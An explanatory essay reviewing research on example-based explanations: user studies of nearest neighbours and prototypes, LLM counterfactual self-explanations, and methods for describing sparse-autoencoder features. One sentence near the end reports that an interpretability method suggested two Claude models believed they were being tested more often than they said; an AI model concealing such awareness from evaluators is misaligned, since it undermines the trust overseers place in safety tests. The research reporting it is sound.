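In a study by van der Waa and colleagues, people given rules or examples as explanations followed the advice more often than people given no explanation (*p* = .049 for rules and *p* < .001 for examples), but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. The researchers conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. But their measure counts all the advice people followed, right or wrong, so it doesn't show how many errors each group accepted. The result for rules depends on excluding one person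 who followed the advice only a third of the time.

The examples in this experiment could hardly have warned participants about wrong advice, because they always showed two past situations in which the system's advice had been correct, even when its current advice was wrong.

In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) found a subtler effect, in which people still recognised a model's errors but rated them as less incorrect when shown examples. Participants judged whether a neural network had read handwritten digits correctly, and some also saw the training images that the network treated as most similar to each digit. Across three experiments, with error rates from 3% to 60%, these examples affected only how people saw the errors. They did not improve trust, which fell as errors became more common. In two of the experiments,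 with 349 participants in all, trust was already lower once more than 4% of the readings were wrong.

Everyone in those experiments could read the digits, so the examples could make an error look more excusable but couldn't hide it. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) repeated the task with digits that participants couldn't read. In this experiment, 96 English speakers saw a network's readings of ordinary digits and of digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. For each script, 12 readings were right and 9 were wrong, and each came with three nearest neighbours. Participants found it harder to tell right from wrong readings in Kannada, and took longer. Since everyone saw neighbours, the experiment doesn't show whether the neighbours helped.

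### Typical neighbours instead of close ones

Nearest neighbours might not help people who don't know the script notice a wrong prediction. When the network misclassifies a digit, the program searches the wrongly predicted class and returns the members that most resemble the input. These are likely to be badly written or unusual members of that class. A reader who doesn't know what the digit normally looks like sees three good matches and has no reason to doubt the prediction.

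*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) presents FGNS, a method that chooses neighbours typical of the predicted class. FGNS first finds which parts of an image matter for each class. It runs LIME on 1,000 training images of a digit and keeps the patches that LIME often marks as important. It then applies SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance), which estimates how much a feature contributes across a whole dataset, by blanking out each patch and measuring how the network's confidence changes over many images of the digit. It discards patches with little effect, groups the rest by shape into seven clusters and keeps the best patch from each, unless two overlap almost completely.

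The program also builds a prototype *P<sub>c</sub>* for each class *c* by taking the median value of every pixel over all the training images of that digit. This prototype is a composite, not a real instance. The program then gives each candidate neighbour *N* from the predicted class a loss:

$$L(N)=\rho\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert M^{i}\odot(N-P_c)\big\rVert^2.$$

Each *M<sup>i</sup>* is a mask that equals 1 inside one of the *k* important patches and 0 elsewhere, and the constant ρ is set to 1. The user sees the three candidates with the lowest loss. Suppose an image had only four pixels, the prototype was (1, 1, 0, 0), and the single important patch covered the first two pixels. The candidate (1, 0, 0, 0) differs from the prototype in one pixel and (1, 1, 1, 1) differs in two, but FGNS ranks (1, 1, 1, 1) higher because both of its differences lie outside the patch.

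This formula does not include the input. In one place, Ford and Keane write that FGNS ranks all the training images of the predicted class, which would give every image classified as a 4 the same three examples. Elsewhere they write that it reorders the neighbours found by an ordinary search, so the input still affects the choice. Either way, the method selects examples that are more typical of the class but less close to the input. In a test on 50 correct and 50 incorrect predictions, its examples were farther from the input than the nearest neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). The second difference is expected, since FGNS selects examples for their closeness to the prototype.

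Ford and Keane tested the method on 98 native English speakers, recruited online and randomly assigned to see either nearest neighbours or FGNS examples. After an introduction to Kannada digits, participants judged 36 readings, half of them wrong, from six classes that the network often confused. Each reading came with three examples, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the reading and how helpful the examples were.

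| Measure | Nearest neighbours | FGNS |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct readings | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Agreement with wrong readings | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Correct judgements of a reading | 65% | 70% |
| Incorrect judgements of a reading | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per reading | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong readings | 3.27 | 3.11 |

FGNS lowered agreement with wrong readings by about 0.6 standard deviations and left agreement with correct ones practically unchanged. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (*p* = .003). With FGNS, people judged about two more of the 36 readings correctly. Ford and Keane do not report this gain separately for right and wrong readings, but if it came entirely from wrong ones, as the ratings suggest, people caught about two more of the 18 errors. The remaining 13% or 14% of judgements were presumably mid-scale ratings.

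People didn't notice that the examples had helped them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples, how much they trusted the system (*p* = .153) or how satisfied they were (*p* = .993). Ford and Keane see this as an advantage because the better examples did not make people trust a system they couldn't check.

The experiment had no group without examples. Earlier results showed that nearest neighbours make errors look more acceptable, so FGNS may only have removed some of that harm. The experiment also had no group that saw the composite prototype, or three typical images chosen without LIME and SAGE. If those had worked as well as FGNS, the search for important patches would be unnecessary.

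Typical examples should also make people doubt some correct predictions, because an unusual input looks wrong beside them. No such effect appeared here, perhaps because most of the correctly read digits were also well written. The effect could be much larger for a doctor whose patient has a rare form of a disease. The share of errors matters too. The network in the 2022 experiment was about 96% accurate, and someone who expects one error in 25 readings may be slower to object than someone who sees one in every two.

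### A driving agent on an unfamiliar road

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, compared typical examples with no examples. Their model, an agent that drives a car round a simulated track, is a prototype network with one stored situation for each kind of action, such as accelerating or braking. In earlier networks of this type, people picked the stored situations by hand.

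Vamshi and Yang automated the choice of prototypes. They ran a trained driving agent, recorded its internal representation of each situation and labelled each representation with the agent's main action. A small network then learned a central point for each action. Training pulled situations with the same action together, pushed those with different actions apart and preserved the local shape of the data. The recorded situation nearest to each central point became the prototype. The resulting agent drove as well as the original, with an average reward of 220.9 compared with 219.6. People rated the automatic prototype for acceleration about as representative as the hand-picked one, and slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions.

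In the main user study, 25 people saw the prototypes, and another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated how likely the car was to drive safely in 20 situations. The car drove safely in the ten from the standard track and failed in the ten from a modified track, which had red obstacles and new types of road.

The groups gave similar ratings on the standard track. On the modified track, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the group with prototypes gave ratings closer to the truth. Vamshi and Yang report no significance test for this difference.

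The result fits the idea that a poor match with the prototypes is a warning. A red obstacle looks out of place next to pictures of an ordinary track, and someone who has never seen the ordinary track can't know that the obstacle is new. But every familiar situation was safe and every unfamiliar one was unsafe, so participants could do well just by treating anything strange as dangerous. The study doesn't show whether prototypes would help people foresee a crash on an ordinary bend, or stop them from expecting one on a strange road that the car can handle. The benefit may depend on the kind of case people have to judge, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, where prototypes helped with altered inputs but not with new ones.

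### Neighbours shown with the model's record

Nearest neighbours can also alert people to a possible wrong prediction if the display includes the model's mistakes on those neighbours. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed participants two neighbours from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. To find out how people decide to overrule a model, they compared this display with LIME's feature weights and had participants think aloud.

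Most of the 26 participants were highly educated and had experience with machine learning. Half judged whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then decided the same cases again with the model's predictions, eight explained with feature weights and eight with neighbours. The model was correct in ten of the 16 cases (62.5%).

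With neighbours, participants were right 71.1% of the time about incomes and 71.2% about professions, better than the model and better than they had done alone (61.1% and 60.0%). With feature weights, they were right 60.6% and 64.4% of the time. Adding up the paper's counts for both tasks shows where the difference came from:

| Cases | Explanation | Right when alone | Right with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
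| Model right | feature weights | 95 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Model right | neighbours | 88 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Model wrong | feature weights | 31 of 78 | 16 of 78 |
| Model wrong | neighbours | 38 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

When the model was right, people made the same number of correct decisions with either explanation. When it was wrong, people shown feature weights did much worse than they had alone, while people shown neighbours did almost as well as they had alone. Neighbours therefore let people benefit from correct predictions without being misled much by wrong ones, but didn't make them better at avoiding errors than they were without the model. Nobody in the experiment saw the model's predictions without an explanation, so it is unclear how much of the loss with feature weights came from the weights rather than the prediction itself.

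The paper's counts also show when neighbours worked as a warning. The table gives the number of cases in which participants decided correctly.

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | When the model was wrong about the case | When the model was right about the case |
|---|---|---|
| both correct | 9 of 33 | 87 of 93 |
| one correct | 5 of 22 | 27 of 37 |
| both wrong | 20 of 23 | no such cases |

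People nearly always reached the right answer when the model had got both neighbours wrong, sometimes even if they had first made the same mistake as the model. They usually accepted the model's error when it had got both neighbours right, which was the case for more than two-fifths of the errors. When it had got only one of the two wrong, most people still missed the error.

The warning was unusually reliable in this sample because the model was wrong about every case where it got both neighbours wrong. A larger sample would probably contain some false alarms. Software could check the model's record on the neighbours and print a warning without showing them. Chen and colleagues did not test that, but the think-aloud comments suggest the neighbours had other uses. One participant changed a guess from "psychologist" to "teacher" after noticing that a neighbour's biography mentioned the same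 organisation.

Some participants said they also overruled the model when they had a strong opinion of their own, as did one who knew what truck drivers earn. Others did so when they found something in the explanation they considered wrong. Feature weights made both harder. Highlighted words drew attention away from the rest of a biography, and people who couldn't judge whether a weight was reasonable tended to defer to the model. A few overruled correct predictions because they disagreed with the exact size of a weight.

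Chen and colleagues use these findings to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Wang and Yin found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature explanations did, but they showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, so people had no mistake to notice, as with the insulin advice. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found less overreliance with examples, using typical members of each class instead of neighbours. They also asked participants to rate how similar the examples were to the input, which may have prompted people to look for a mismatch.

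A record of mistakes should be especially useful to people who know little about the subject, since it takes no expertise to see that the model got both neighbours wrong. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with neighbours. This is weak support, because people chosen for their low scores tend to do better the next time anyway. Participants were also poor judges of what helped them. Eleven preferred feature weights and ten preferred neighbours, but seven of those eleven had made better decisions with neighbours.

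### Comparing neighbours and editing the input

Two similar training examples can both be unrepresentative. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, instead let doctors explore the 50 most similar examples. Their network sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into a normal class and three kinds of irregular beat. The display shows how many of the 50 training heartbeats belong to each class and orders them by similarity. Users can select any group and see its curves overlaid. The prediction is the most common class among the 50, so users can also see similar heartbeats from other classes.

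In another version, users could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the heartbeat curve and see how the neighbours changed. This let them make their own counterfactuals and semi-factuals.

Eleven physicians and three medical students judged 12 heartbeats with each of three displays. One showed the prediction with its probability and LIME's highlights, another showed the neighbours, and the third added the editor. Four of the 12 predictions were wrong.

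| Display | Agreed with correct predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| Neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

With highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. Half of the participants at some point leaned towards the right answer, but found reasons in the curve for the wrong prediction after seeing it. With neighbours, agreement with wrong predictions fell by 25 percentage points, or about 14 of the 56 decisions. Participants often asked for more information about the patient, a sensible response in a clinic, rather than saying that the model was wrong.

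These participants could judge whether a match was good, unlike English speakers looking at Kannada digits. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal heartbeats, but a participant saw that these had a small wave that the patient's heartbeat lacked. The irregular neighbours lacked it too, so the participant correctly chose the irregular class. The participant could make this comparison because the display included neighbours from outside the predicted class.

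The editor did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions any further, although participants always used it last, when they had the most practice. Ten of them used it to test a hypothesis. One thought that the model had called a heartbeat irregular because it was narrow, stretched it, watched the neighbours become more normal, and then felt surer of the prediction. But the test showed only that the model responds to width, which doesn't make the prediction correct. Editing was more useful as a warning when a tiny change reversed the prediction. The students often didn't know what to test.

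Poor matches also sometimes confused people. Only 2.7% of the training heartbeats belonged to one of the irregular classes, so the program couldn't always find 50 good neighbours for such a heartbeat and filled the list with others. Participants saw that these neighbours looked wrong, but didn't realise that the model had been trained on too few heartbeats of that kind. Suresh and colleagues suggest telling users how the training data are distributed so they can recognise this problem.

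## Examples in explanations of language models

The doctors who stretched and compressed a heartbeat curve had to think of each change themselves, but someone who uses a language model can ask it to edit the input so that its answer would change. The edited version may still get the same answer as the original, because writing an edit is a separate task from making a prediction. Readers will nevertheless naturally take the edited version as a counterfactual that lies just across the decision boundary.

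### How far models miss their own boundary

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how good such edits are. They chose prediction tasks small enough to run each model on every possible input. In one task, the model predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from only its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which gives 1,600 combinations. The other two tasks are predicting income from age and education, and heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Because the researchers had every prediction, they could look up the nearest input that led to a different prediction.

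Seven models took part, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each made a prediction and then proposed an edit to reverse it. The researchers gave the edited record to the same model in a new conversation, where its first answer could not influence the second. They called the edit valid if the prediction changed. To measure distance, they used a standard formula that takes the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range and averages these shares. The overshoot of a valid edit is

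$$d(x,x')-d(x,x^{*}),$$

where *x* is the original input, *x′* the model's edit and *x\** the nearest input with a different prediction.

When the request set no limit on the size of the edit, nearly all edits were valid, but they changed far more than necessary. All of o3's edits reversed its prediction, with an average overshoot of 0.42 on the house task. This is equivalent to unnecessarily moving one of the four features across its whole range and another two-thirds of the way. When o3 had to raise a house's price above the threshold, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, which is obviously expensive even without an explanation.

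The researchers then asked the models for the smallest edit that would reverse the prediction and explained how they would measure an edit's size. The edits became much smaller, but most no longer reversed the prediction. On the income task, the average share of valid edits fell from 97% to 36%, and o3's share fell to about 40%. The table shows o3's average overshoot, counting only valid edits, and how often it found a smallest possible edit.

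| Task | Overshoot, any edit | Overshoot, smallest edit requested | Smallest edit found, any edit | Smallest edit found, when requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House price | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

No model found the smallest edit more than 32% of the time on any task. The small edits that worked seem to have worked mainly because the original input was close to the boundary.

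Mayne and colleagues tested whether the edits failed because the boundary shifts with the wording of the question. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on 50 rewordings of the income task, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation either, because o3 picked the nearest of four records in all 1,000 trials. The more likely cause is that the models don't try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never tried to predict its own answer to the edited record, and it often wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to some other model. Instructions to predict its own answers step by step raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

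The researchers suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. In *Would this change your answer?*, models trained to explain themselves still often described their own behaviour wrongly, so adding such a reward may not be enough.

### Why an invalid edit is worse than none

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that makes the same decisions. The model refuses the applicant at (45, 90), who asks what would have changed the answer. At an income of 45, the true debt limit is 50.

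If the model answers "you would have got the loan with an income of 200 and no debt", the applicant learns almost nothing, but the statement is true. If it answers "you would have got the loan with a debt of 70", the applicant will wrongly conclude that the limit is between 70 and 90. An applicant who then pays off 20 will be refused again. With no explanation, the applicant would at least have known that the limit could be anywhere.

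The record (45, 70) can still be useful. If the lender runs the model on it and gets another refusal, it can truthfully tell the applicant "even with a debt of 70, you would not have got the loan". This semi-factual rules out the range that the false counterfactual pointed to. The harm comes from presenting the record with a prediction that nobody checked.

### Larger models and longer texts

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, repeated the exercise with text. Ten open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, edited film reviews and pairs of sentences in which one might or might not follow from the other. The smallest models reversed their own predictions in 4% to 51% of cases, depending on the task and the model family, and the largest in 87% to 94%. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each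 doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between general ability and success, but the open models they tested all had at least 27 billion parameters, so they could not have seen the difference between small and large models.

These edits could have been far from the boundary, despite the high rates for text. In the example that Kalyvas and colleagues print, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit turns every complaint into praise, so a reader can't tell whether replacing "dull" alone would have reversed the prediction. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar each edited text was to the original, but nobody can list every possible review to find the nearest one that reverses the prediction, so overshoot of the kind that Mayne and colleagues found would go unnoticed.

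Edits that look more sensible to people can also be less likely to reverse a model's prediction. In one condition, models first named the words behind their prediction and then changed only those words. When the largest Qwen model edited reviews this way, the share of edits that fell on passages people had marked as evidence rose from 54% to 60%, but the share that reversed the prediction fell from 94% to 83%. Other models improved on both measures. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons first can make an explanation look better to people without making it a more accurate account of the model.

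Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't settle how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends self-explanations on other grounds, arguing that they help predict a model's behaviour on similar inputs. It objects that most earlier tests either changed one concept at a time, which doesn't show how several interact, or made irrelevant or incoherent edits. It instead tests explanations on real records from the same dataset and measures similarity by the number of features that differ. An explanation can do well on such a test without locating the boundary exactly. For example, "I refused because the debt is twice the income" would help predict the decision for many applicants like the one at (45, 90).

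### Running the model on each edit

Designers can avoid false counterfactuals by checking every edit before anyone sees it. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) does this in a loop. A language model edits the text, and the program runs the explained model on the result. If the prediction has changed as intended, the program stops. Otherwise, it prompts the language model to try again, supplying the failed edit and feedback such as the explained model's confidence, the words that most affected its prediction, or the language model's own criticism of the edit.

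With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, a single attempt changed the predicted topic of a news article 42% of the time, and the loop with written criticism raised this to 90%. For film reviews, the rate rose from 92% to nearly 100%. Predictions of whether one sentence follows from another were harder to change, and the rate rose only from 40% to 57% when the editor could change just the first sentence. These are not self-explanations, because the explained model was BERT, an older and much smaller language model. But the same loop would work for a model that explains itself, as long as each check takes place in a new conversation.

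Even when the loop fails, the program detects the failure and can leave out the example. The failed attempts are also useful because each one is a semi-factual. The program could show the last failed attempt beside the first success, as a pair from opposite sides of the boundary.

The loop stops at the first edit that reverses the prediction, which may not be a small one. The news articles it edited successfully were less similar to the originals than those from the single attempt (0.53 against 0.71, where identical texts score 1). A program could then go through the changes one by one and undo each one that isn't needed to keep the prediction reversed. For the small tables that Mayne and colleagues used, it could instead run the model on all the records, at most 1,936 of them, and report the nearest one that reverses the prediction.

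### Describing part of a model by its strongest examples

Researchers also use examples to explain what a part of a language model does. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, the model computes long lists of numbers. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation on that token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the list into a much longer one in which all but a few dozen numbers are zero. Each position in the longer list is called a feature, and it is often easier to say what a feature responds to than what a neuron responds to.

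A large model can have millions of features, each of which needs a description. According to a forum post, *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, the standard method is to collect the texts that activate a feature most and look for what they have in common, using a language model when there are too many features for people to describe. These texts serve as the feature's prototypes, but they are extreme rather than typical. Most texts that activate the feature do so less strongly, and nobody has looked at them.

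In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the examples that most activate a neuron can suggest a clear meaning that other data contradict. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at what activated individual neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website all asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and were about events such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from a collection of novels, someone took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

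Someone who saw only one of these collections would have described neuron 221 confidently, and other neurons were similar. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples, compared with 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

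The researchers also picked random directions in the space of activations, which are combinations of neurons with no special role in the model. The top examples for these directions had a pattern 82% of the time, as often as those for real neurons. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top examples in almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and look alike, just as the ten northernmost houses in a country are probably in the same town. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, so the pattern differs between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions along which a concept became steadily more common, so some patterns were real, but the top examples alone can't show which.

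### A feature for "mentions of money"

The top example for an invented feature is "She withdrew 500 dollars from the bank", with an activation of 9 on the last word. A language model describes the feature as "mentions of money". Two more texts test this description. The table shows whether each of three possible descriptions predicts that the feature will activate.

| Text | Activation | "Mentions of money" | "Financial institutions" | "The word *bank*" |
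|---|---|---|---|---|
| She withdrew 500 dollars from the bank | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| We fished from the river bank | 1 | no | no | yes |
| He paid the plumber in cash | 0 | yes | no | no |

The top example fits all three descriptions, so it gives no reason to prefer the first.

The text about the river bank shows that "mentions of money" is too narrow, because the feature activates on a text unrelated to money. More top examples would probably not have revealed this, since all of them might have been about finance. The text about the plumber is an exception that mentions money without activating the feature, so the description is also too broad. This text also rules out revising the description to "money or rivers", which would have fit the first two texts.

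Only "the word *bank*" fits all three. A better description might add that the financial sense activates the feature more strongly. Someone could still dismiss an activation of 1 as noise and settle for "financial institutions". To choose between the two descriptions, a researcher could test the sentences "The plane had to bank steeply" and "The credit union approved her mortgage". The first should activate the feature if the feature responds to the word, and the second if it responds to financial institutions.

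### Sampling weaker activations

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used system for writing and scoring descriptions of features. It collects texts that activate a feature, marks the active tokens in 40 short excerpts, and has Llama 3.1 70B write a description from them. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict which excerpts in a new mixture activate the feature.

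The researchers call this test "detection." In a variant called "fuzzing," the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens in each excerpt fit the description. In the main comparisons, each feature had 100 excerpts that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random excerpts that did not, so guessing would be right half the time.

Both tests measure simulatability, with a language model in place of a person. They would expose the error in "mentions of money" if the sample included enough examples about river banks. In the paper's example, a description based only on top examples was about buffers that separate or protect one thing from another. A description based on excerpts from the whole range of activation also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it raised the detection score from 74% to 93%.

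A wider sample can also make the pattern harder to find. When given the top examples of another feature, the model described them as being about food, often leftovers, and this description scored 89%. When given the wider sample, it wrote a vague description about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 54%. Over more than 500 features, however, descriptions based on wider samples scored higher on average. The median score was 74% for detection and 76% for fuzzing, compared with 51% for random descriptions.

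These scores overstate how well a description picks out activating texts in ordinary use, because half the test excerpts activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. Suppose a description fits 90% of the activating excerpts and only 1% of the rest. It would score 94.5% on the test. But among 100,000 ordinary excerpts, 100 of which activate the feature, it would fit 90 of those 100 and 999 of the others, so only about one in twelve of the excerpts it fits would activate the feature.

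### Texts that fit the description but leave the feature inactive

Random excerpts also make the test too easy. Hardly any contain the word "bank", so they can't show whether a feature responds to the word everywhere or only in some contexts. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that descriptions are often too broad, covering most of the activating texts but also many others. The problem gets worse in larger autoencoders, whose features are more specific.

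The remedy is to include texts that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, like near misses for an arch. Paulo and colleagues suggested taking two features that point in nearly the same direction and using texts that activate only the second as counterexamples for the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this, with up to 50 such texts and 50 random ones per feature. Two language models write the descriptions, and each tests the other's.

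In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose inactive sentences by their similarity to the active ones. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods, whose descriptions tend to be too broad and to miss features with several meanings. Their own method splits a description into components and revises it step by step, so a feature for "bank" could have separate entries for finance and rivers.

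A language model can also write counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses two kinds: texts that contain no reasoning but still activate a supposed reasoning feature, and paraphrases of activating texts that keep the meaning but fail to activate it. Feature 1430 evidently responded to vocabulary, although "reasoning" would have been a natural description of its top examples, which included a step in solving an equation and a plan for answering a question. The feature activated just as strongly on plain descriptions of objects and artworks that used words such as "cube", "rectangle" and "accurately", and it stayed inactive when a paraphrase changed the words of a top example but kept its plan.

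The test can also run in the opposite direction. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model sees only the description and writes varied sentences that should strongly activate the feature. This catches descriptions that are too broad, because a model given "mentions of money" will soon write something like the plumber's cash payment. It is less likely to catch descriptions that are too narrow, because a model given "banks as financial institutions" would never mention a river, and every sentence it wrote might activate the feature as expected.

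Newer systems repeat such tests and revise the description after each one. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) can insert every word in the model's vocabulary into a short template to see which ones activate a feature. It can also change the feature's activation and observe the effect on the model's output. Another agent, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), generates, refines and ranks several hypotheses about a feature. A word-by-word search would find "bank" quickly, but a short template gives hardly any context, so the search would not distinguish the river sense of the word from the financial one.

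*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests scope differently, using Serbian sentences written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Only the script differs, so any difference in a feature's activation must come from the script. A feature that tracks a concept should respond to both versions.

### How reliable the descriptions are

A high score does not prove that a feature is meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network, such as the directions that define the features, stays random during training. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. Training does matter, since a completely untrained autoencoder scored only about 55% in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. But a high score evidently doesn't require learned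 directions. BERT's random directions also had top examples with clear patterns.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a program can pass some tests of a feature's description without using the description. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores the results of fuzzing tests on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. In the activating excerpts, the software marks the most active tokens, 1.9 of them on average. In the other excerpts, it marks a number of tokens calculated in advance for each feature, 3.6 on average. Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the number of marks in an excerpt differs from the number calculated for that feature. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of excerpt, was 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

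When Chen removed the cue, the score of the language model being tested stayed at the same level, so the finding doesn't mean that the models relied on the cue. The study also doesn't show that published rankings are wrong. Chen argues that a score of 84% is not very informative by itself, and that researchers should report it next to the best score possible without the description.

Chen also ran a fairer test, on excerpts cut at random places in ordinary text. A scoring model predicted the activation of 49 features on every token. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when given the right descriptions, and 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in activation.

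The laboratories that build these tools are also cautious about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post about a newer method, Anthropic writes that the outputs of its earlier tools are still "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". At the end of 2026, a description based only on top examples is a hypothesis about a feature. It deserves more confidence if it has also passed tests on weak activations, similar texts that don't activate the feature, and a second dataset, but many published descriptions have been tested only against random excerpts.

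Some researchers now try to avoid inferring descriptions from examples. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, call descriptions based on observed activations superficial, and train a language model to describe a feature directly from its direction in the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method that turns a model's activation at one point in a text into readable sentences. Anthropic has used this method in safety testing, where its output suggested that two Claude models more often believed they were being tested than they said.

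Such a sentence is a local explanation, because it describes one activation on one input. The illusion of top examples can't affect it, but it has the same gap as "income above 40". When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the method indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit" before it reached that word. Researchers would have to run the method on longer poems, and on poems with harder rhymes, to find out whether the model plans ahead in those too.
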